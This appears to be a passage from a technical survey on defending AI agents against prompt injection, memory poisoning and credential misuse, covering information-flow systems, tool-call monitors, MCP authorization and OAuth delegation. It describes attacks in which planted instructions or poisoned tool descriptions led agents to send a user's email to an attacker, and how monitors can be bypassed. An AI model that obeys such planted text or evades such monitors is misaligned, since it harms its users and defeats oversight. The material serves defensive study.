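*MemPoison* (2026) found corruption rates of 55–67% across ten undefended agents. Memories stored as intact chunks of text were the most vulnerable. Summarizing memories weakened the attack somewhat, and splitting them into separate facts weakened it more. This pattern fits the lower rate at which Mem0 saved the hostile text, though refinement raised that rate from 61% to 77%. MemoryDojo tested no Claude models, so it doesn't show whether the very low injection rates in the Trajectory Labs evaluation would carry over to memory.

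### Keeping labels on stored results: SPA

Suppose an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Girrens and Wang use this case to explain why SPA extends information-flow control across requests. The invoice might contain a hostile instruction, or simply an attacker's account number. SPA keeps three things for each stored result:

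- the value itself, which the planning model never sees
- its confidentiality and integrity labels
- a description of its format and purpose, which the planning model can see

The planning model writes the description of purpose before any tool runs, so an outsider's text can't affect it. On Tuesday, the model reads the description and adds a retrieval step to its plan. The stored value keeps its original labels when retrieved, and software checks the whole plan before executing it. If the payment tool requires trusted inputs, the attacker's account number fails the check even though a day has passed. A genuine invoice from the same source would fail too, because SPA has no way to endorse it.

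SPA assumes that the user's requests are trustworthy and that whoever installs it has set the labels and tool policies correctly. To test it, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into episodes of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
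| Stored values visible to the planning model, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values reduced performance only slightly. When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, the agent found and reused it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The label checks reduced performance much more than hiding the values did, as they had on AgentDojo's original tasks.

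The test shows little about what the agent gains in return, because attacks almost never succeeded even when the stored values were fully visible. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests delayed poisoning. The case for SPA's memory therefore rests on its design. Running it against MemoryDojo's refined attacks would be a much better test.

### Recording what each service has received: GAAP

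GAAP, first published in April 2026, deals with private data that leaves the agent and later comes back. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an airline the user's passport number to check them in for a flight. Later the user asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, but the user might not think of that.

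GAAP stores the user's private details in a database under names such as "date of birth". The agent writes a plan using these names, and GAAP's interpreter fills in the values and tracks where they go. A separate database records which items the user allows each outside party to receive. If a tool call would disclose an item to a party and the user hasn't decided whether to allow it, GAAP pauses and prompts the user. It saves the answer unless the user permits the disclosure "just once".

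A disclosure log handles the airline case. When a call to an outside party e returns data, GAAP gives the result these labels:

L(result) = {this call} ∪ {i : GAAP has sent item i to e, and e may return it}

The log shows that the airline has the passport number, so GAAP labels the airline's confirmation as possibly containing it and prompts the user before the confirmation goes to the friend. A short description of each tool lists which items it can return. A food-ordering service, for instance, might return the list of dishes but never the password. If a tool has no description, GAAP assumes that it may return anything it was sent.

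GAAP does not rely on the model or the text it reads being trustworthy, and it needs no labels for trusted and untrusted data. It does need accurate tool descriptions and a user who keeps private details out of the prompt. It protects only confidentiality, so if Monday's invoice contained a false account number, GAAP would not stop the payment on the ground that an attacker supplied the number.

Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GAAP blocked every unauthorised disclosure. All seven attacks worked on some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five worked against Conseca, and five against an agent whose calls a second model judged. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the unprotected agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn, a benchmark with less predictable tasks. These completion figures assume the user approves every disclosure.

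On those two benchmarks, GAAP cost 2.9 times as much to run as the unprotected agent and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28. Over a series of 100 tasks, the user had to answer 1.5 questions per task with GAAP, compared with 0.2 with Conseca. Without saved permissions, GAAP would have required 3.8.

Saved permissions also have a drawback that the tests don't capture. If a user is misled into permanently allowing a disclosure, GAAP will apply that permission to every later task, much as an agent applies a poisoned preference. The user can revoke it, but must first realise that something is wrong.

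### What summaries lose

Agents summarise when they save memories and when a long conversation no longer fits in the context window. Zhou and Zhang warn that a summary may combine facts with an approval and obscure who supplied each part and exactly what the approval covered.

In the report task, suppose the manager writes that the reviewed report can go to Alice, and the consultant mentions in a memo that Bob will need the same figures. A model might condense these into "The report is approved for Alice and Bob." Nobody approved sending the report to Bob, but an agent reading this note a week later can't tell. The note also omits the condition that the report must be reviewed. This could happen without any attack, since the consultant may have mentioned Bob innocently.

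Ordinary labels prevent some of the damage. If the summary carries the join of its sources' labels, the memo makes the entire summary untrusted, and software will not accept the summary as an approval. But this also makes the manager's genuine approval unusable. Keeping each statement separate would help, as would storing approvals outside the summary in a form that software can check.

Zhou and Zhang suggest linking every claim in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that source may influence. Before the agent acts on a claim, software could check that the original statement supports it and that its author had the authority to make it. The links are hard to maintain when a model rewrites and merges claims from several sources, and Zhou and Zhang present this as an open research problem.

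Rewriting content when storing it in memory weakens some attacks but makes the surviving ones harder to trace. A person reviewing the memory could see that a verbatim copy of a hostile email looks like an email from a stranger, but would have little reason to doubt it once a model had rewritten it as "The user prefers invoices to go to this address".

### Copies that outlast their source

If the user loses access to the approved records, the assistant can no longer open them, but its notes and drafts may still contain what it read. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking access to a source blocks future reads, but information already stored needs separate controls on its use and release.

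A memory system could store a link to each source and check the user's rights whenever the agent follows it. Loss of access would then take effect at once. The agent would have to reread the source every time, though, and would lose the information if someone deleted the file. If the system stores the text itself, it has to record the source of every copy and summary so it can find them when access changes.

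Deleting the entry that first stored a planted instruction often doesn't remove the instruction from memory. In the MemoryDojo tests, an agent that retrieved the instruction sometimes acted on it, and the memory system then saved a record of that session too. With the refined attacks, between 37% and 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction did so from at least one entry that had acquired it after the original attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries may also make the instruction look like an established requirement.

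Copies can also end up in a model that a company trains on its documents. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* proposes letting people use such a model only if they have access to all its training data. Under this strict rule, a person who lost access to a single training document would also lose access to the model.

No control inside the agent can recall a report that Alice has already received. GAAP's disclosure log can at least show the user which outside parties hold a particular item, so the user knows whom to ask to delete it. The log misses anything the user uploaded without going through GAAP.

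## Checking tool calls against what was permitted

Since nobody can recall a report from Alice's inbox, software has to check the email before it goes out. The natural place to do this is the tool call, where the model's free-form text becomes a named function with specific arguments. In the report task, a call goes through these steps:

1. The model generates structured text, such as send_email(to="alice", attachment="S"), where S is the finished summary.
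2. The harness parses the text into a tool name and arguments, and rejects it if it doesn't fit the tool's format.
3. A monitor, which is ordinary software, compares the name and arguments with the policy.
4. If the policy allows the call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's context. Otherwise the tool never runs, and the model gets an error message.

### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor whose policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. In their notation, a rule for the report task could be:

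allow send_email when { to == "alice" and attachment == "S" }, fallback return "Only S may be sent, and only to Alice"

Conditions can also compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule matches. An organisation can add fixed rules that take priority over those for the task, so no task's rules can permit what the organisation forbids.

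The fallback specifies what happens when a call is denied. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message with the reason and a reminder of the original task. This message can affect how many tasks agents complete. In a customer-service test in *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no monitor and 68.9% when the monitor refused calls without explanation. When it explained its refusals, they completed 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop from the rate with no monitor. None of the 1,702 calls that the monitor stopped was executed.

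A policy written at the start may prove too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The policy first allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a policy-writing model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. Later, the agent reads a hostile email containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction also misleads the policy-writing model, that model will propose adding the email-sending tool.

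Progent lets the second of these updates through automatically and holds the other two for approval. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas about numbers, text and other values can be satisfied, checks whether an update widens the agent's permissions for any possible set of arguments. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one still counts as widening. Progent can therefore use a policy model that reads untrusted text, which Conseca cannot do, without letting that text silently expand the agent's permissions. But the solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion from a hostile one, since both the to-do list and the attack arrived by email. The user has to decide, either directly or by setting a rule for approvals.

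### The Progent experiment

Progent first appeared in April 2025, and the results here come from a later revision. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. They approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports the corresponding change in task completion, which fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack and rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

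Most of the protection came from the first policy. With no updates, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.5% of the time. Only 6% of proposed updates were expansions, so asking a person about them would have been a small burden. Manual review reduced the attack success rate to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. They also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that need no extra permission.

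The 39.9% baseline is now out of date. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two undefended models from 2026 resisted all 20 attacks in a sample of AgentDojo's banking cases. They still proposed some calls that the attacker wanted, and a monitor with a list of known payees blocked seven of those calls.

A much simpler defence also did well with GPT-4o. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalyses AgentDojo's published logs for a filter in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. With this filter, the attack success rate was 6.5%, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did without the filter. But a filter can't restrict a tool that the task needs, such as email in the report task. Restricting such a tool requires a policy with conditions on its arguments.

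*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested its monitor by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if an attacker had completely taken over the model, so that the model's own resistance would not affect the results. With the monitor running, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four of these succeeded because the policy had no rule against a particular combination of calls.

### Rules about events, history and resources

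*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds rules around events. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule is triggered before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. Other responses are to stop, to run a predefined action, or to have the model reconsider, though reconsidering relies on the model's judgment again. Rules can also be triggered by a change in the environment, such as a self-driving car detecting rain, or by the end of a task.

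With AgentSpec, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules by hand for these kinds of hazard, so the test shows that AgentSpec can express suitable rules, but not how well it handles hazards that the rules' writers did not anticipate. A test on a coding agent gives better evidence of that, because rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.3% of risky cases that o1 had not seen.

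Whether a call is safe may depend on what came before it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result in a graph. An edge connects two events if the first may have influenced the second. Policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

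This rule blocks an action if it sends something outside, may depend on untrusted input, and may depend on sensitive data. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, opens an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE blocks the email, but would have allowed the same call if the agent had read only public material. Rules can also require an earlier event, such as an approval.

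Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a forbidden action never runs, provided that the monitor intercepts every action the policy covers and the recorded facts accurately describe what happened. Michael and Roesner note that the guarantee applies to FORGE's design and that nobody has verified the code.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo by adding it to an agent that already repeated the user's request after each tool call. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but task completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter information-flow policy reduced completion to 33.2%. Like other strict systems, FORGE lets labels spread through the model, which probably explains part of the drop in completion.

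FORGE did better with business rules. In simulated airline customer service with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. The agents could correct themselves after a refusal, and the median check took less than a millisecond.

AC4A attaches permissions to resources, so one permission covers every tool that reaches the same resource. In Progent, each tool needs its own rule. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, give the example of read access to a calendar for June 2026:

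Year(2026)::Month(June), read

The calendar application supplies a function that takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. A second function subtracts the permissions the agent has, and the call proceeds only if nothing remains. With the June permission, the agent can check its user's availability in June but cannot look at July or add an event on 29 June. The same permission controls a browser agent by covering parts of the calendar page before the agent sees them.

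Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game and a flight booking but don't measure how well it stops attacks. They trust each application's mapping to be correct. If a calendar's mapping lists a call as reading only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will let an agent with access only to January see the February data too. On web pages, any element missing from the mapping stays visible. AC4A also can't directly express a limit such as "purchases under $200".

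The four systems could restrict the report task as follows.

| System | Possible rule | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Allow the email tool only for S and Alice | The conditions for every tool that can send data |
| AgentSpec | Before any email, ask the user if the recipient is not Alice | The triggers, and the code that tests each condition |
| FORGE | Block the release unless a review of S came before it | The record of events and what influenced them |
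| AC4A | Allow the creation of messages to Alice | The mail application's mapping from calls to resources |

### How a correct policy can still let a message reach Bob

Suppose the user permits the assistant to send S to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. To give the assistant access to the mail service, the system issues a permission that contains only "send mail". If the assistant later tries to send S to Bob, the mail service correctly finds the permission valid and delivers the message. Zhou and Zhang use this case to show that the user's restriction can be lost between components even when each one works properly.

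They state what should hold instead:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | In the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The policy the user approved | S may go to Alice |
| M(P) | The credentials and checks that implement it | A permission to send mail |
| E(M(P)) | Everything those controls allow to happen | Any message to any address |
| α | A mapping that restates concrete effects in the policy's terms | An address and an attachment become "S goes to Bob" |
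| ⟦P⟧ | Everything the policy permits | S goes to Alice |

The condition is that the policy must permit everything the controls allow, once that is restated in the policy's terms. Here the controls allow "S goes to Bob" but the policy doesn't, so the condition fails. The controls may be stricter than the policy, but then the agent can't do some useful work. Progent's test for updates looks similar, but it compares one policy with another, so it can't detect a restriction that is lost when the system issues a credential.

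The mail service could check the recipient and content itself if its permissions can express them. Otherwise, a monitor has to check them before the request reaches the service. The monitor works only if the agent can't use the mail permission another way, such as through a script that contacts the service directly.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. In its tests on AgentDojo's travel tasks, an attacker's calendar event got past the monitor because the compiled check was weaker than the written policy clause. The same event got through with both agent models tested.

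Software can check Zhou and Zhang's condition mechanically under three assumptions:

- The policy and the descriptions of what tools do must be in a language that always lets a program settle the question, such as Datalog or conditions over finite lists.
- The mapping α must never leave out a possible effect. If an address might be a mailing list that includes Bob, the mapping has to assume that Bob will receive the message.
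- Nothing may happen through a route that bypasses the checks.

If the policy limits the order or total of actions, the sets must contain whole histories of actions. "Send S only to Alice" is easier to put in this form than "send nothing embarrassing."

### What tools do and what their descriptions contain

The second assumption requires knowing what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive that data, and what it may change. The contract for the hosted analysis service in the report task would state that the service sends the records to another company. A monitor could then compare the possible effects of each call with the policy. The monitor may block legitimate work if a contract lists effects the tool can't have, and it may miss a violation if the contract omits effects the tool can have.

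Effect contracts are still a proposal, but *PACE* (2026) describes a similar monitor. It freezes a call's arguments, works out the call's effects from declarations in the tool's schema, and traces where each argument came from. If the declarations are inaccurate, the monitor can make the wrong decision.

Most tools provide the model with a description, in ordinary language, of how to use them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that these descriptions can carry an attack. The model reads the entire description, while the user may see only a short version. In one experiment, the researchers connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a trusted mail tool and to a tool from another server that supposedly added numbers. The second tool's description contained false instructions about the first. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different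 recipient. The attack didn't require the agent to call the second tool.

A monitor that checked recipients would have stopped those emails, because the wrong address was in the arguments. The user's confirmation window was less help because Cursor did not show the full arguments. Current models may be harder to fool than those of April 2025, but better models do not solve a separate problem. Invariant Labs pointed out that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it. They recommended that clients record a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved version, and check the current version against it before use.

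*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) extends this idea into a system of signed and versioned tool definitions for MCP. The supplier signs a definition that includes the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions. The client checks the signature and stores a hash of the definition the user approved. Any change requires a new version and a new approval, and the client detects a definition that has changed without a new version number. This makes it hard to impersonate a known supplier or quietly rewrite a description.

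A signed tool definition can still be false. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose supplier later changes its server code so that the tool also uploads financial documents. ETDI can include a hash of the server's interface, which would reveal a change in the requests the tool accepts. But if the supplier changes only what the server does with those requests, every hash still matches. Zhou and Zhang make the same point about a tool that starts forwarding data to another company while its name and arguments stay the same. The user's permission should be reviewed after such a change, but the client can't see that anything has changed.

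ETDI also depends on suppliers and clients adopting it, and on users reading the new approval requests. Bhatt and colleagues present a security analysis and a demonstration, but no measurements of attacks.

### Harmful calls that satisfy the rules

Even an accurate monitor allows harm that the policy permits. In the NOMOS tests, attackers couldn't send money to a new account, but they diverted payments to payees already on the approved list. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't forbid sending them. A permission can also remain in force after it has served its purpose. Sharma and Grossman note that an agent given write access to change one calendar event could later use that access to delete another event on the same day.

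Tighter rules would catch some of these calls. A payment rule could specify the payee, the amount and the invoice, but whoever writes it must already know all three. In the report task, no condition on the recipient would help if an outsider's document had corrupted the figures in S, because Alice would still receive the intended file with those figures in it.

Other effects never appear in the call. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its external tools without changes to the agent, but it then misses tools built into the agent itself. Shell commands are even harder to check, because one call can run a program that does almost anything. *LEANGUARD* includes them among the tools whose effects its monitor can't determine, and the monitor stopped calls for that reason. Stopping such calls is safe, but of little use to a programmer whose agent needs a shell.

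Services can also do more than a call appears to request. If the assistant creates a calendar entry and lists Bob as a participant, many calendar services will email him an invitation with the entry's full text. A monitor that treats the call only as a change to the calendar will not check whether Bob is allowed to receive that text.

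## Credentials and access to external services

Once a monitor allows a call, the request goes to a service that has no information about the user's goal or the monitor's policy. A mail service, for example, receives a message to send and a credential, and must use these to identify the caller and whom the caller is acting for.

The crudest way to give an agent access to a service is to give it the user's password. The agent can then do anything the user can, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user, and the user can revoke the agent's access only by changing the password. OAuth replaces the password with a token that expires and permits fewer actions. The scopes that MiniScope selects are OAuth scopes.

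### One user, one agent and one mail service

OAuth has four parties. In the report task, the user owns the mailbox, the assistant's harness is the *client*, and the mail service is the *resource server*. The *authorization server*, which the mail company often runs too, logs the user in and issues tokens. Sending the report then involves these steps:

1. The client generates a random secret and opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request contains the client's ID, the scope it wants ("send mail"), the address of the mail service, a return address, and a hash of the secret.
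2. The user logs in on that page, so the client never handles the password. The page lists what the assistant is asking for, and the user consents.
3. The authorization server sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code.
4. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so a thief who has only the code can't redeem it. This check is called PKCE.
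5. The authorization server issues an access token.
6. When the model calls the email tool, the client attaches the token to the request. The mail service checks the token and then sends the message.

The token might contain the following fields:

| Field | Value | What the mail service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The authorization server | That it trusts this server, and that the signature is genuine |
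| Subject | The user | Whose mailbox to use |
| Client | The assistant's software | Whether it accepts this software |
| Audience | The mail service | That the token was issued for this service |
| Scope | Send mail | That the scope covers this request |
| Expiry | 15 minutes from now | That the token is still valid |

Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, so a short lifetime limits what a thief can do. But many agent tasks last longer than 15 minutes, so the client may also receive a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens while the user is away.

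### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

An agent can reach a service under the user's name alone, or under its own name and the user's together. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, supports both. The client gives the authorization server a token for the user and, optionally, a second token for whoever is acting, and gets a new token in return. With *impersonation*, the new token names only the user:

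{ subject: user }

With *delegation*, it also names the actor:

{ subject: user, actor: { subject: report-assistant } }

If the assistant sends the report to Bob while impersonating the user, the mail log shows that the user sent it. With delegation, the log shows that the assistant sent it for the user. Delegation also lets the mail service treat the assistant differently from the user, for instance by limiting how many messages the assistant may send in an hour or by blocking it without locking the user out.

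The token in the table above names the assistant's software but not the particular agent. Thousands of people may use the same software, and one person may run several agents with it. Naming the actor restricts it only if the service has a rule that uses the name.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. One token identifies the user, a second identifies and describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the other two and specifies what the user has authorised the agent to do. A service that receives a request can verify all three and trace the action to a person. South and colleagues also suggest translating a user's limits from ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. This translation can go wrong in the same ways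 as the policy compilers described earlier, and a correctly signed delegation token will then carry the mistake to every service.

### MCP's authorization rules

*Authorization* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026, sets the rules for agents that reach tools over the internet. The MCP server, which offers the tools, is the OAuth resource server, and the MCP client, which is part of the agent's harness, is the OAuth client. A separate authorization server issues the tokens, although the company that runs the MCP server may host it too.

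Authorization is optional in MCP, and MCP's authorization rules cover only connections over HTTP. A server running on the user's machine normally gets its credentials from its environment instead.

A client may have no information about a server before contacting it. Its first request carries no token, so the server rejects it and points the client to a document that names the authorization server to use. A server that the client may have no reason to trust therefore determines where the user logs in. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that one MCP client may deal with many servers and authorization servers at once. Several of the rules keep those relationships separate.

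**Resource indicators.** The client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, both when it sends the user to log in and when it redeems the authorization code. It must include the name even if the authorization server ignores it.

An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it, a check called audience validation. Suppose the assistant uses a weather server and a mail server that share an authorization server. Without this check, whoever runs the weather server could take the token the assistant sent and try it on the mail server. The protection is incomplete if the authorization server doesn't support binding tokens to an audience.

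An MCP server often calls another company's service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to that service, a practice called **token passthrough**. The server must instead act as an OAuth client and get a separate token from the other company's authorization server. A service that accepted the forwarded token would be accepting a token meant for the MCP server, which defeats audience validation.

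**Issuer checks.** In a *mix-up attack*, an attacker runs one of the authorization servers a client uses and tricks the client into treating an honest server's code as coming from the attacker's server. The client then sends the attacker both the code and the PKCE secret, so PKCE doesn't help. To prevent this, the client must record the issuer it expects before it opens the browser. Before sending the code anywhere, it must check that the issuer named in the response exactly matches that record. The client may still proceed if the response doesn't name an issuer and the server hasn't advertised that it would. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

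When a client registers with an authorization server, it must use the resulting credentials only with that server. If an MCP server moves to a different authorization server, the client has to register again.

The issuer comparison and the binding of credentials are new in the July 2026 version, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate announcement. Resource indicators have been mandatory since June 2025, but WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that they and audience validation are "still widely omitted". Many real deployments therefore probably don't meet the written rules.

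The July version also deprecates Dynamic Client Registration, which lets unvetted clients register themselves. The preferred replacement uses a web address as the client's ID. The authorization server fetches a description of the client, including its permitted return addresses, from that address. This ties the client to a web domain, but if the client's return address is on the user's computer, another program on that computer can still impersonate the client.

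One of the rules sits badly with least privilege. If a token lacks a scope, the server can refuse the request and list the scopes it needs. The client then computes

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ Cₙ

where Sₙ is the set of scopes it has requested so far and Cₙ is the set the server has just listed. Adding the sets together stops the client from losing permissions it still needs. But nothing in the formula removes a scope after the step that needed it, so an agent that does many jobs through one server may end up with permissions for all of them.

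### The confused deputy in an MCP proxy

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. A proxy typically registers with that company once and uses the same client ID for everybody. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this fixed ID, automatic registration and a consent cookie can together let an attacker in. With a proxy for a mail company, the attack would run as follows:

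1. The user connects an honest assistant through the proxy and consents on the mail company's page. The mail company stores a cookie in the user's browser to record consent for the proxy's ID.
2. The attacker registers another client with the proxy, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends the user a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The user clicks the link. The proxy forwards the browser to the mail company under its usual ID.
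4. The mail company finds the cookie, skips the consent page and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy completes the login and sends a code of its own to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker redeems this code for a token and uses the proxy to reach the user's mailbox.

The proxy is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The mail company recognises only the proxy, and the user did consent to the proxy, but on behalf of a different client. Most of the usual checks pass:

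| Check | Does it stop the attack? |
|---|---|
| PKCE | No. The attacker started the login and chose the secret. |
| Exact match of the return address | No. The attacker registered that address. |
| Audience validation | No. The token really is for the proxy. |
| Issuer comparison | No. The client making the comparison belongs to the attacker. |
| The proxy's own consent page for each client | Yes. The login stops at step 3 until the user approves the attacker's client. |

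MCP therefore requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each automatically registered client before forwarding the browser. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* advises developers to protect the consent form with a random value stored in a secure cookie, since an attacker's website might otherwise submit the approval for the user. Even a secure consent page relies on the user noticing an unfamiliar client. Deprecating automatic registration will help as proxies drop it, but for now they can keep it for compatibility.

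### Keeping secrets with a custodian

In the mail example, the model writes the recipient and the message, and the client adds the token afterwards, so the model does not need to see the token. If the token were in the model's context, a planted instruction might get the model to reveal it, and an attacker could then use the mailbox without the agent.

A *custodian* is software that stores secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. The agent asks for an operation on "the user's mail account", and the custodian adds the token to the outgoing request, much as GAAP fills in private details when its model has only their names. The custodian has to run where the agent's tools can't reach it, because an agent with a shell could otherwise read a secret from a file or an environment variable.

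The custodian also needs to check where each request is going. If it attached the mail token to requests for any web address, a hijacked agent could send the token to an attacker's server. The custodian should strip the secret from responses, in case a service repeats it in an error message.

Hiding a secret from the agent does not prevent its misuse. A hijacked agent can still ask the custodian that holds the secret to send the report to Bob, and the custodian will comply unless it or a monitor checks recipients. But hiding the secret forces the attacker to work through the agent, where those checks apply, and the attacker loses access when the agent stops.

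Meta says that its assistant Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses them from secure storage (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complains that Muse appears to capture and store its customers' credentials. Both statements could be true, because Meta could store a password without showing it to the model, but that leaves open which company should hold it. According to a Perplexity blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), credentials in its Comet browser stay on the user's device, which avoids that particular dispute.

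### What a scope leaves out

The "send mail" scope loses the restriction to Alice and other details of the original permission. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a credential may fail to record the purposes and conditions that came with the permission.

| Scope | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Read mail | Which messages, for what purpose, and where their contents may go |
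| Send mail | To whom, with what content, and how many messages |
| Make payments | To whom, how much, and for which invoice |

Providers could define narrower scopes, but a separate scope for every recipient and amount would be unmanageable. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests instead lets the client send structured details, such as a payee and an amount. The user consents to those details, and the service can compare them with the actual payment. But both the authorization server and the service have to support the format, and somebody has to know the details before the agent starts.

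Purpose is harder to enforce than a recipient or an amount. The mail service receives the same request to read a message whether the assistant is writing the user's report or collecting material for an attacker. A token could include a purpose, but the service couldn't verify it from the request. Software that follows the data afterwards, such as Fides, can better enforce the purpose because it tracks where the message's contents go.

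### Five ways delegated authority fails

Coarse scopes are one entry in a longer list by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards. They assume that the infrastructure works as designed and ask how an agent can still act without proper authority. They find five ways:

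| Authority is not properly… | Meaning | Possible case in the report task |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The grant is too broad, lasts too long, or grows as it passes along | The mail token also covers deletion |
| Attested | No verifiable record links the action to the permission behind it | A log shows a message to Bob but not what allowed it |
| Enforced | The system doesn't check current authority when the agent acts | The user cancels the report, but an open session sends it |
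| Authenticated | An impostor holds the credential, or the system takes proof of identity as proof of continuing authority | A thief uses the assistant's token |
| Interpreted | The action is permitted but isn't what the user meant | Alice gets the full report when the user wanted her to have a summary |

Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system in which failed attestation created a security hole. The system signed the permissions and the request separately, and an adversary attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. A single signature covering both fixed the problem.

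All five get worse over time. A user might set up a task at nine in the morning, and the client might refresh its token at three the next morning. The refresh can succeed even if the user no longer wants the task done. Bucci and colleagues call it "ghost execution" when valid credentials keep authorising actions after the purpose has ended. They want systems to track the task's lifetime separately from the credential's, and to evaluate authority when the agent acts.

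Bucci and colleagues also propose that systems track whether the person behind the agent can still direct it, using five states from "normal" to "permanently incapacitated". An agent whose user seemed impaired would carry out only what the user had authorised in advance for that situation, and would hold any new instructions. Incapacity is a real problem for an agent that manages an elderly person's money. But the proposed signals include engagement patterns and behavioural baselines, so the system would have to monitor its user closely, and a wrong inference could lock a competent person out of their own affairs. The proposal also leaves open who would have the authority to judge that a user is impaired. Checking that a task is still wanted seems more practical, because the user can confirm it directly.

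### When the user consents and the service objects

OAuth works only if the service cooperates, because the service decides whose tokens to accept. A browser agent can work without that cooperation by using a session where the user has already logged in. In Token Exchange's terms, the agent then impersonates the user, and the service may not be able to tell that an agent is involved.

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over an AI agent's use of Amazon's store. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the user's computer. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity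 chose not to identify the agent in the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon could have used that line to block the agent.

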